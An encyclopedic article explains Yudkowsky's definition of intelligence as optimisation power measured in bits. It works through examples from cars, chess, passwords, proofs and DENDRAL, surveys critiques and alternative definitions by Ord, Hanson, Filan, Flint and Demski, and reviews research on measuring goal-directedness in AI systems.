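# Intelligence as the ability to hit small targets in large search spaces

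## What the definition says and how it is measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2008 that a mind's power is its ability to hit small targets in large search spaces. He meant that a capable mind brings about results that it ranks highly and that would almost never occur by chance, such as a working car, a won game of chess or the proof of a hard theorem. Yudkowsky called this ability optimisation power and measured it in bits. Each extra bit means that a result at least as good was half as likely to occur by chance. He defined intelligence as optimisation power that a mind achieves with few resources and in many domains.

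He developed these ideas while arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI could do enormous harm or good. He needed a notion of power that did not depend on whether a machine is conscious or resembles a human. He argued that calling an AI "mechanical" will not protect anyone if it can steer the world into outcomes that rank high in its own preferences.

### Search spaces and targets

A search space is the set of all possibilities under consideration. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky considers both the possible futures a planner chooses among and the possible designs an inventor chooses among. His example of a design is a car. If all its parts or atoms were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not carry anyone anywhere, even as a cart. His later post *Optimization* adds that a Toyota Corolla contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Someone who tried one random arrangement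 of them every Planck interval (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds) would wait many ages of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. Most small changes to a working car also make it worse. If only the parts of the air conditioner are shuffled, nearly every arrangement gives a car that still drives but no longer has working air conditioning.

The standard for "worse" and "better" is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. A driver, for example, ranks a Corolla above a Corolla with a broken air conditioner, and ranks both above a heap of parts. The target is everything in the search space that ranks at least as high as the outcome reached, so if the outcome is a Corolla, the target also includes every better car. The Corolla is not optimal, because a tiny fraction of possible designs are faster, safer and more economical. Yudkowsky still called it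 optimised, because its designers had to hit a minute target to get a car that good.

The ranking has to be consistent. In evolution, one gene variant (allele), A, can outcompete B, B can outcompete C, and C can outcompete A. A population that cycles through these variants is not moving up any ranking, and Yudkowsky declined to describe it as optimising.

Chess shows the same thing with plans instead of designs. A typical position offers a few dozen legal moves, and often only one or two of them preserve a win, so a player who picked legal moves at random would soon lose the game. The baseline distribution is the set of probabilities the outcomes would have if nothing were optimising. In chess, the baseline could be random legal moves, and for the car it is the random jumble. A different baseline gives a different measurement, and critics object that the choice is often arbitrary.

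Search spaces become large because possibilities multiply. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten choices give 1,024, 20 give about a million, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If n components can each take k values, there are kⁿ possibilities. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956) considered a problem with a thousand components and a hundred possibilities for each. A machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years to test them all. If the solver could settle the components one at a time, 100,000 tests would be enough, which would take a little over a day at one test a second.

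As a problem gets bigger, the target usually grows much more slowly than the search space. Adding a part to a machine multiplies the number of possible arrangements by the number of places the part could go, but only a few of those places leave the machine working. The target's share of the space therefore tends to shrink exponentially as parts are added, so blind trial quickly becomes impractical.

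An optimiser is any process, with or without a mind, that reliably moves things towards outcomes high in some preference ordering. Yudkowsky counted natural selection as one, with an implicit ordering that places more efficient replicators higher. Audiences sometimes told him that this sounded like the creationist argument that nobody could get a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms. He agreed that shaking the box wouldn't work, but said the creationists' mistake is to leave out natural selection. Mutations arise by chance, but which of them survive is not a matter of chance, and over a few billion years the surviving mutations accumulate to produce a rabbit. Good designs are improbable only relative to a random draw, and an optimiser makes them probable. Yudkowsky offered this description as an approximation for both evolution and humans, since neither has fully consistent preferences.

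### From heuristic search to steering

The idea of thinking as search is as old as artificial intelligence. Researchers in the 1950s realised that a program could search for solutions to problems they didn't know how to solve, as long as it could try candidates and check whether each one worked. Plain search was too slow for anything but toy problems, so much early work went into heuristics, which are rules of thumb that help a program avoid unpromising candidates.

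Ashby equated intelligence with selection. He argued that candidates are easy to generate, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce them endlessly. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as binary code, spell out any given equation of 13 symbols more than a hundred thousand times a second. He wrote that what is remarkable in a genius is "the discrimination with which the possibilities are winnowed". He also measured selection in bits. If a man chooses Green from the only two plumbers he knows, he makes a selection of one bit. If his secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, that is a selection of 15.6 bits, because the same plumber has been selected from a much larger set.

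Three decades later, Lenat and Feigenbaum, two leading figures in AI, came close to Yudkowsky's wording. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in "what appears a priori ...". The word "appears" matters because they argued that intelligent performance comes mostly from specific knowledge. A chemist who knows the rules of the field doesn't have to search the immense space that a layman sees. Their main example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. They credited its success to the chemical knowledge built into it rather than to a clever search method.

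Yudkowsky published his own version on 23 June 2008 in a blog post originally titled *Optimization and the Singularity*. He returned to it that September and in October, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure ranks results instead of sorting them into right and wrong answers, as Ashby's examples do, so it can give credit for a result that is very good but not the best. In 2013 MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* gave the institute's working definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, and described this definition as still imprecise.

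The most recent restatement is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book describes intelligence as the work of predicting and steering. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares the word with "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of predicting and steering counts as intelligence. The stock market, for example, predicts short-term share prices better than any individual can, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

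Steering is almost unchanged from 2008, when Yudkowsky was already writing about minds that steer reality into regions higher in their preference ordering. Prediction was mostly implicit then, since a mind that chooses among plans needs some idea of where each plan leads. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two, which shows a difference in how they can be graded. A prediction has an objective score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A score proportional to the probability itself would reward overconfidence. If an AI has good grounds for giving rain an 80 per cent chance, an honest answer would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty would earn 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest answer has the highest expected score. Because there is only one reality to predict, minds that start from the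 same information converge on the same predictions as they improve.

Steering does not converge in this way. Two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war make much the same predictions but want opposite results. One has to supply the preference ordering before counting any bits, and a high score does not show what the optimiser prefers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that prediction and steering are less separate in any actual machine than in theory, because good prediction itself requires steering: a mind has to plan and carry out experiments to learn how the physical world behaves.

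### The formula and some worked cases

Write x for the outcome that an optimiser reached. Its optimisation power is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P comes from the baseline distribution. If the baseline treats all outcomes as equally likely, P is simply the number of outcomes in the target divided by the number in the search space, which is how Yudkowsky first put it. The version with an explicit baseline comes from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a restatement of May 2023, and it also covers cases in which some outcomes are likelier than others from the start.

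Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the optimiser gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so P is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good. With N equally likely outcomes, the scale runs from 0 to log₂ N, so an optimiser can't score highly in a small search space.

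An outcome so good that chance would match it only once in a million attempts measures 19.9 bits, or about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. One in a trillion is about 40 bits. Logarithms are convenient here because the probabilities shrink so quickly as outcomes improve. Yudkowsky remarked that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

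A password of eight lower-case letters is one of 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible strings. Each letter contributes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so entering the right string hits a target of 37.6 bits. A guess with seven letters right scores zero bits, because all wrong strings fail equally and every string in the space is therefore at least as good as that guess.

Formal proofs of a fixed length behave in much the same way, except that the target can hold more than one string. Let a proof be a string of n symbols from an alphabet of k, and let M be the number of such strings that a proof checker would accept as proofs of the theorem. Then

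OP = n log₂ k − log₂ M

Strings of 200 symbols from an alphabet of 32 form a search space of 1,000 bits. Finding a proof of the theorem takes the full 1,000 bits of optimisation power if only one string proves it, and about 980 bits if about a million do. The number of strings that prove it, M, is usually unknown, but because the measure is logarithmic, misjudging M by a factor of a thousand changes the answer by only about 10 bits.

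Biologists arrived at the same formula independently. Szostak introduced it in 2003 as "functional information", a measure of how few of a molecule's possible sequences perform some function at least as well as a given sequence. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) illustrates it with ten-letter messages that would bring a fire engine to a burning house on Main Street, such as FIREONMAIN or possibly a misspelling of it. If about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings work, the formula gives 37 bits (the chapter gives 36). The biologists' "degree of function" has exactly the same role as Yudkowsky's preference ordering. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland and colleagues propose as a law of nature that functional information increases in any system whose many configurations undergo selection for a function. They apply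 it to minerals and stars as well as to living things.

### How bits add

Suppose an optimiser works on two systems that have nothing to do with each other, and reaches x in one and y in the other. Chance would have to do at least as well in both. For independent systems that probability is the product of the separate ones, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

OP(x and y) = OP(x) + OP(y)

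The bits add up quickly over a long chess game. If a player has 32 legal moves in each of 40 positions, only 2 of them preserve the win each time, and the opponent punishes every mistake, then each choice is worth 4 bits and the whole game 160. A player moving at random would make all 40 choices correctly once in 2¹⁶⁰ games, or roughly once in 10⁴⁸.

Whether the scores of separate parts can simply be added depends on what counts as doing at least as well. Suppose two dice both land on five. The probability of a five or better is 1/3, which gives 1.58 bits per die and 3.17 for the pair. This sum is correct if each die has to do well by itself. If only the total matters, a four and a six are as good as two fives. Of the 36 possible rolls, 6 reach a total of ten or more, so the score is only 2.58 bits. When success in one part can make up for failure in another, the target is larger, so the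 separate scores add up to more than the joint score.

Within a single search, the bits from each stage can be added without assuming that the stages are independent, because each stage starts with the candidates left by the previous one. Lenat and Feigenbaum recorded how many candidate molecular structures remained for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N as DENDRAL received more chemical knowledge. The right-hand column converts their counts into bits.

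| Knowledge in use | Candidates left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | starting point |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 | 20.0 |

The total is about 25 bits, assuming that the surviving structure is correct and that all 43 million candidates are equally likely under the baseline. Four-fifths of those bits come from the rules for a single kind of measurement. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's view of where DENDRAL's strength lay, and it shows that optimisation power can come from what a system has been given as well as from how it searches.

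Yudkowsky also connected these bits to bits of entropy (disorder) in physics. If a switch decides whether the world survives and nobody knows its position, forcing it to the safe setting takes one bit of optimisation. By the second law of thermodynamics, one bit of entropy must then go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, which nobody minds. On this account, optimisation is possible because preferences don't depend on most features of the world, so the disorder can go into those.

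### Uncertain results and whole plans

Most actions can lead to more than one outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore defines the optimisation power of an action as the average OP of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each. For example, if an action has an even chance of leading to the best (3 bits) or the fifth best (0.68 bits) of the eight outcomes above, its optimisation power is 1.84 bits.

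That figure is less impressive than it looks, because random choices also average more than zero bits. Someone who picked one of the eight outcomes at random would average 1.09 bits, and with a very large number of equally likely outcomes that average rises to 1.44. The measure separates skill from luck only when the score is well above the average for chance, or when a modest score keeps recurring.

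The average has another weakness, which comes from the preference ordering: the ordering ranks outcomes but does not record how much better one is than another. Suppose one action gives an even chance of a one-in-a-billion outcome, worth 30 bits, or the worst outcome, worth none. It averages 15 bits. Another action reliably gives a one-in-a-thousand outcome, worth 10 bits. By this measure, the gamble is stronger optimisation. But if the 10-bit outcome is a comfortable life, the 30-bit outcome a slightly more comfortable one, and the worst outcome death, hardly anyone would take the gamble.

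To deal with such cases, Yudkowsky replaced the ranking with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes and so also measures how much better one is than another. He then moved the search from outcomes to plans. A plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by the probability of that result. The optimisation power of the chosen plan is −log₂ of the fraction of all plans whose expected utility is at least as high. If only 4 of a traveller's 1,024 possible routes, including the chosen one, have an expected utility that high, the choice scores 8 bits. It still scores 8 bits if a freak storm ruins the journey, because the score depends on the plan's expected utility, not on the actual result. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score either, because the plans keep the same ranking.

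The measurement depends on an observer's probabilities, and the planner may know more than the observer. For example, a driver who has heard about roadworks may choose a route that looks foolish on the map. Yudkowsky noted that an observer who knows less than the planner will underestimate the planner's power. The observer can detect this when the planner's plans keep producing better results, on average, than the observer calculated they would.

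### What anyone can actually compute

Yudkowsky presented the formula as an ideal rather than a practical tool. He wrote in *Optimization* that nobody can measure optimisation exactly outside small and formal domains. He grouped exact measurement with perfect Bayesian updating (revising every belief in exact proportion to the evidence) and perfect maximisation of expected utility, which are also beyond any real reasoner. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he called the formula a "gold standard", a simple mathematical statement of what more complicated and efficient algorithms are meant to achieve.

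An exact figure requires a list of every item in the search space, with its baseline probability, and a way to rank each item against the outcome reached. Both are available for the password. For a formal proof, each string is easy to check, but there are far too many to check them all. In the fire-engine example, the strings are easy to list, but it is hard to find out how a fire department would respond to each one. Neither requirement can be met for the Corolla, so no one can say what fraction of the arrangements of 10²⁹ atoms would make a car at least as good, except that it is extremely small.

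The biologists' version has the same problem. Wong and colleagues write that the calculation is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. Even when researchers have found one configuration that works, they generally cannot tell how many others in the space work as well or better.

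## When an improbable outcome shows that something was aiming at it

A large number of bits is evidence for an optimiser over chance, even when nobody can calculate the exact number. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treats this as ordinary Bayesian updating, in which an observer compares how probable each explanation made the outcome. Suppose a stranger opens a safe with a six-digit code at the first attempt. A random guess works one time in a million, while someone who knows the code succeeds every time. An observer who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the stranger knowing the code should now put them at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

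An observer can infer that something was designed without knowing what the designer ultimately wanted. Yudkowsky gives the example of alien machinery drifting in space. If someone found that it contained flexible cables that carried huge currents without resistance at high temperatures, they would recognise the cables as an excellent way to move electricity and could infer that something had designed them, without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

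### Predicting the destination without the route

The same reasoning can be used to predict outcomes. An observer who believes that something is a strong optimiser and knows its goal should expect it to reach that goal, even if nobody can foresee the steps. Yudkowsky's example in *Belief in Intelligence*, from October 2008, is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't guess whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took different turns. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

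Most physical forecasts require following the steps in between. To predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, for example, one normally has to track every collision. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky contrasts the billiard table with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An opponent can predict Deep Blue's victory far more easily than its moves or the final position.

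Someone too weak to judge a player's moves can therefore still test a belief about that player's strength. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky's guess at the best move would be the same for either player, so he would predict the same moves from both. His belief that Kasparov is better shows only in the higher probability he gives to a Kasparov win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

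Chess ratings put numbers on such beliefs. Under the Elo system, a player who is rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Rating officials calculate the ratings from results alone, without looking at a single move. Anyone can then check the forecast against a few thousand games between players 200 points apart. If the stronger players scored 60 per cent instead of 76, the ratings would be wrong.

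One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that everyone can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can trace its path off all the bumpers, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another reader answered that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will go, whereas predicting Kasparov's result requires knowing that he is trying to win. This is slightly too strong, since the true odds of every move in every position would also be enough to predict the result of the chess game. But nobody has those odds for Kasparov, and knowing his goal lets us predict the result very well without them.

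A third reader pointed out that this is familiar to control engineers. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by responding to these changes. A predictable outcome reached by an unpredictable path is therefore a sign of control, but producing it takes very little intelligence.

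### What it costs to suppose a goal

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic difficulty in reply to *Optimization*. Without limits on what preferences a thing might have, an observer can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences. For example, if 30 coin flips give a jumbled string of heads and tails, a mind that wanted that exact string would have produced the same result.

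Yudkowsky's answer uses minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor. A message that fully records what a system did can list the observations directly, or it can first state the system's goal and how powerful the system is, then add only what those facts leave open. Supposing a goal is justified only if it makes the whole message shorter. For the 30 flips it doesn't, because naming the desired string takes 30 bits, as many as the record itself, and claiming that a mind wanted it takes extra bits. If the next 30 flips gave the same string again, stating the goal would save 30 bits, which might be enough to make the message shorter overall. Yudkowsky added that most things worth calling optimisers keep their preferences for longer than anyone observes them, and that members of one class, such as humans, often want similar things. An observer can therefore learn the preferences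 from some of the evidence and test them on the rest.

Describing an outcome in terms of a goal can shorten the message even when nothing was aiming at that outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row. The raw record takes 1,000 bits. "The coin wants to land heads and always succeeds" might take only 40, but "the coin always lands heads" might take 20 and predicts the same flips. Yudkowsky therefore also required that there be no better description that avoids talk of goals.

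The driver meets this condition once the record includes more than destinations. If it shows only that 20 trips all ended at the airport, "the car always ends up at the airport" is as short a rule as the one about the coin. But a goal also explains why the driver goes round a closed road, stops for petrol when the tank is low, and heads for a different airport on the day the flight leaves from there. Without the goal, each of these facts needs its own line in the message.

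Whether the condition is met depends on who is observing. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which states the idea mathematically, also treats the stance as optional and notes that one system generally allows many such interpretations. Two observers can therefore disagree about whether something is an optimiser while agreeing on every physical fact about it.

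### What the bits leave out

Another reader objected that the formula for optimisation power has the same fault as the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Both add up the probabilities of a whole range of results, whereas Bayesian updating needs the probability of the actual result, with and without an optimiser. If every optimiser is known to exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

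The objection is right, and to answer it we have to say what scores an optimiser would be likely to get. Suppose there are very many outcomes, all equally likely by chance, and that an optimiser, if there is one, is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 200 bits. An optimiser then has a 1 in 200 chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits, while a random outcome has a 1 in 2,048 chance. Such a score favours an optimiser by about 10 to 1, far less than the 1,024 to 1 that 10 bits might suggest. Each further bit doubles the ratio, so a score of 20 bits is still strong evidence, at more than 10,000 to 1. Scores below about 7 bits count against an optimiser, even though their improbability might seem to favour one.

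Creationists go wrong at a different step. The improbability of getting a rabbit by shaking a box rules out a random jumble, but it does not favour a designer over natural selection, because that improbability is the same whichever of them produced rabbits. Choosing between the two requires comparing how probable rabbits are under each.

### Bottle caps, livers and disturbances

Even when an optimiser was at work, an observer can credit the wrong object. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), considered the idea that a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A water bottle's cap passes this test, since without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep water in.

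Comparing message lengths rules out the cap as an optimiser, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description than one that involves goals. Filan thought his liver was a harder case because it is very complicated. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and almost nothing else it could do would leave him with more money. But it seems absurd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins. Filan still believed the biochemical description was less precise. A commenter doubted this, with good reason, since the goal of a high bank balance predicts almost nothing about bile. Even so, the case shows that a part's good effects elsewhere are a poor guide to what the part is doing.

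Filan later gave a counterexample in the other direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the test of absence implies that he is not optimising for a win, though he obviously is.

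Alex Flint proposed a different test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). A physical system, taken as a whole, passes if it moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, and still gets there after a disturbance. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program corrects the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A team building a house also passes, because the builders would replace a wall that someone removed overnight.

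The bottle cap fails Flint's test, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint declined to say whether the liver is an optimiser. He argued that a person earning money in an economy is an optimising system, but that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

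A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also passes Flint's test, as does a growing tree. Flint accepted both and treated optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from a shove but not from a barrier in its way, whereas a robot charged with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Unlike Yudkowsky's bits, Flint's test does not measure how improbable the final state was. Its advantage is that an experimenter can carry it out by disturbing the system and watching what happens.

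### Whether an optimiser has to search

Abram Demski, who had suggested the bottle cap to Filan, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process tries many candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best, as a program does when it tests thousands of designs. A control process gets only one attempt, as a heat-seeking missile does when it corrects its course in flight. The missile's "small target" is small only compared with flights that never happened, so an observer has to decide what an unguided flight would have looked like before counting any bits.

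A chess program acts as a controller in the game, since it can't take back a bad move, but it also searches through many possible continuations to choose each move. The table shows Flint's test alongside the question of whether a system searches internally.

| System | Gets back on course after a disturbance? | Searches internally? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | After a few kinds | No |
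| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's limits | No |
| Tree | Yes, often even after felling | No |
| Chess program | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes |

Some researchers call a system an optimiser only if it searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper on AI safety, defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Demski objected that this definition leaves out powerful controllers such as plants, and that a controller could do serious harm without explicit planning.

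It is also unclear how often trained AI systems search in this sense. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that they will do so less often than people assume. Human programmers like search because it can be written as a very short program, but it uses a lot of computation every time it runs. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts a network that has a fixed amount of computation available. It may therefore favour a large number of rules of thumb that link situations directly to actions. Such a network could still pursue a goal, as a thermostat does. The post allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, where there are no shortcuts to learn. In the comments, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the narrow meaning of "search" and applied the word to any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution,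 even if it compares few candidates.

Yudkowsky didn't require an optimiser to search internally. He counted natural selection as one because of the outcomes it produces, and an AI that reliably achieved its goals using rules of thumb would be just as powerful as one that reached the same results by planning. Internal workings matter when people need to identify an optimiser before running it. Filan therefore wanted a definition they could check by reading the algorithm, since they would prefer not to run a dangerous optimiser to test its behaviour.

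### Measuring goals in AI systems

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) tried to turn these ideas into a measurement. They start from Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a possible goal, they model something that pursues it with some level of skill but is otherwise as random as possible, and they choose the skill level that best fits the system's behaviour. The score is how much better this model predicts the system's choices than a uniform guess does, measured by the average logarithm of the probability each assigns to those choices.

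MacDermott and colleagues' simplest case is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model scores −0.50 and a uniform guess scores −0.69, so the goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. The measure also falls when a goal is easier to achieve. When they enlarged the goal region in a small grid world from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have done well. Yudkowsky's measure in bits also falls when the target grows, for the same reason.

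Hanson's problem also arises here. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals that concern something else, such as where the mouse ends up, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The score then depends on which variables the researcher chooses, and a system can score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that no objective measurement of goal-directedness is possible. Xu (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, notes that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings, and offers a simpler one that has so far been tried only on toy problems.

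Behaviour alone also leaves it unclear whether a system that fails was aiming at something else or was unable to succeed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate the two by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it moved through grid mazes towards a goal square. When they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the key was its goal.

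They then trained a small network to decode the model's map of the maze from its internal activations. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. That suggests that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a weak goal, though some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves in an open grid are often equally good. The activations also contained some information about the model's plan. Before the model began its written reasoning, a decoder correctly predicted all five of its next moves 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. It is less certain that the model uses the decoded map and plan to choose its moves. In preliminary tests, the researchers changed its moves only when they altered the activations in every layer at once. Altering a single layer at the positions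 where they had read the map had no effect.

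## How the measure depends on the baseline, the preferences and the difficulty of search

Optimisation power measures how rare a result is relative to a chosen baseline, not how hard it was to find. A trivial program can therefore get an enormous score, and two observers who choose different baselines can score the same act very differently.

### Rare results that are easy to find

In comments on Yudkowsky's posts of October 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord described two problems. The first asks a program to output 10 million bits in which every bit matches its neighbours. Only two of the 2 to the power of 10 million possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so either answer scores 9,999,999 bits. The second asks for 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so a song scores less. But a few lines of code can print a constant string,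 while producing a song seems much harder and a much better test of intelligence.

Ord guessed that the songs outnumber the constant strings by millions to one, which would lower the score by only about 20 bits. The ratio is probably much larger, because small changes to a recording rarely spoil it. If a million of the bits could take either value without spoiling the song, the target would contain at least 2 to the power of a million strings, and the song would score at most 9 million bits.

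Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that the constant string seems easy only because a human immediately sees the short program that produces it. Inventing that program takes work, but the mind does it without noticeable effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester that answered yes or no would find a song sooner than a constant string, because more strings would pass as songs. Yudkowsky concluded that people are judging "impressiveness", a more complicated notion that has to be built out of optimisation power.

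*Measuring Optimization Power* argues that people take a human level of intelligence as their starting point instead of random noise, so they give little credit for a solution that is obvious to them, even if no chimpanzee would ever find it. It gives this as one reason why people said that AI had made no progress. People also count repeated work differently. Deep Blue's programmers had to write the program only once, but it had to find good moves afresh in every game.

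Another commenter noticed that Yudkowsky's reply relies on a tester that returns only yes or no. Suppose the tester instead returns the number of neighbouring pairs that differ. A searcher can then flip every bit after a chosen position, which affects only the pair at that position, and keep the change if the number falls. This takes at most 9,999,999 tests, one for each pair, compared with about 2 to the power of 9,999,999 for random guessing. The commenter expected the song to remain much harder even with graded feedback.

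In the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter compared two tasks. One is to find the number y for which x + y = z, given x and z. The other is to find values for the yes-or-no variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If y has 1,000 binary digits, and the formula has 1,000 variables and only one solution, both answers score 1,000 bits. Any computer can do the subtraction instantly, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every such formula. The commenter concluded that the odds of succeeding by chance are a poor measure of how sophisticated an algorithm is.

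The structure of a search space can matter more than its size. *Counting Arguments and AI* argues that the size of an evolutionary landscape doesn't matter as long as the landscape is smooth enough for a population to keep moving uphill. Yudkowsky accepted that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he denied that a space has a single inherent difficulty. For example, on a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a human can use calculus to jump ahead. He preferred to ask how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well, and to keep measuring the bits themselves against random selection.

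His reply successfully defends the formula as a measure of rarity, but not as a measure of ability. We can infer from 9,999,999 bits that the output was not random, but not that its source could do anything else.

A different baseline gives a more intuitive answer. Suppose the baseline is a random program instead of a random string, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. If a 100-bit program can print the constant string, that string now scores at most 100 bits. The song almost certainly scores more, since a program that produces a song has to be longer. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In another exchange, Ord argued that nobody can pick out the simplest language without already having a measure of simplicity.

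### Buttons, tacos and the choice of baseline

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons. One brings about the possible world the presser most prefers, and the other produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher if the baseline treats all possible worlds as equally likely.

The gap nearly disappears if the baseline is a random press of one of the two buttons. The best world then has probability 1/2 and scores 1 bit, and the taco scores 0. Random presses are the right baseline for judging how well the person chose. A count of all possible worlds measures how unusual the result is, and whoever built the button deserves most of the credit for that.

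The same commenter compared getting a taco in Berkeley, California, with getting one in a desert. If every possible world counts equally, the two outcomes score the same, although the first takes a short walk and the second might take a long journey. A baseline that reflects the surroundings corrects this. If aimless wandering would lead to a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But the commenter thought that finding the right baseline was "the entire problem". To know the odds of finding a taco in the desert, we must already know how hard it is to get one there, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

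The score also mixes the optimiser's ability with the difficulty of its task. Another commenter imagined two identical agents, one with an easy goal and one with an impossible goal. The first succeeds and gets some bits, while the second may get none, even though it would have done just as well with the easy goal. Preferences alone can also raise the score. Someone whose favourite outcome is watching television at home can reach the top of their preference ranking every evening. If all possible worlds count equally, their score is enormous.

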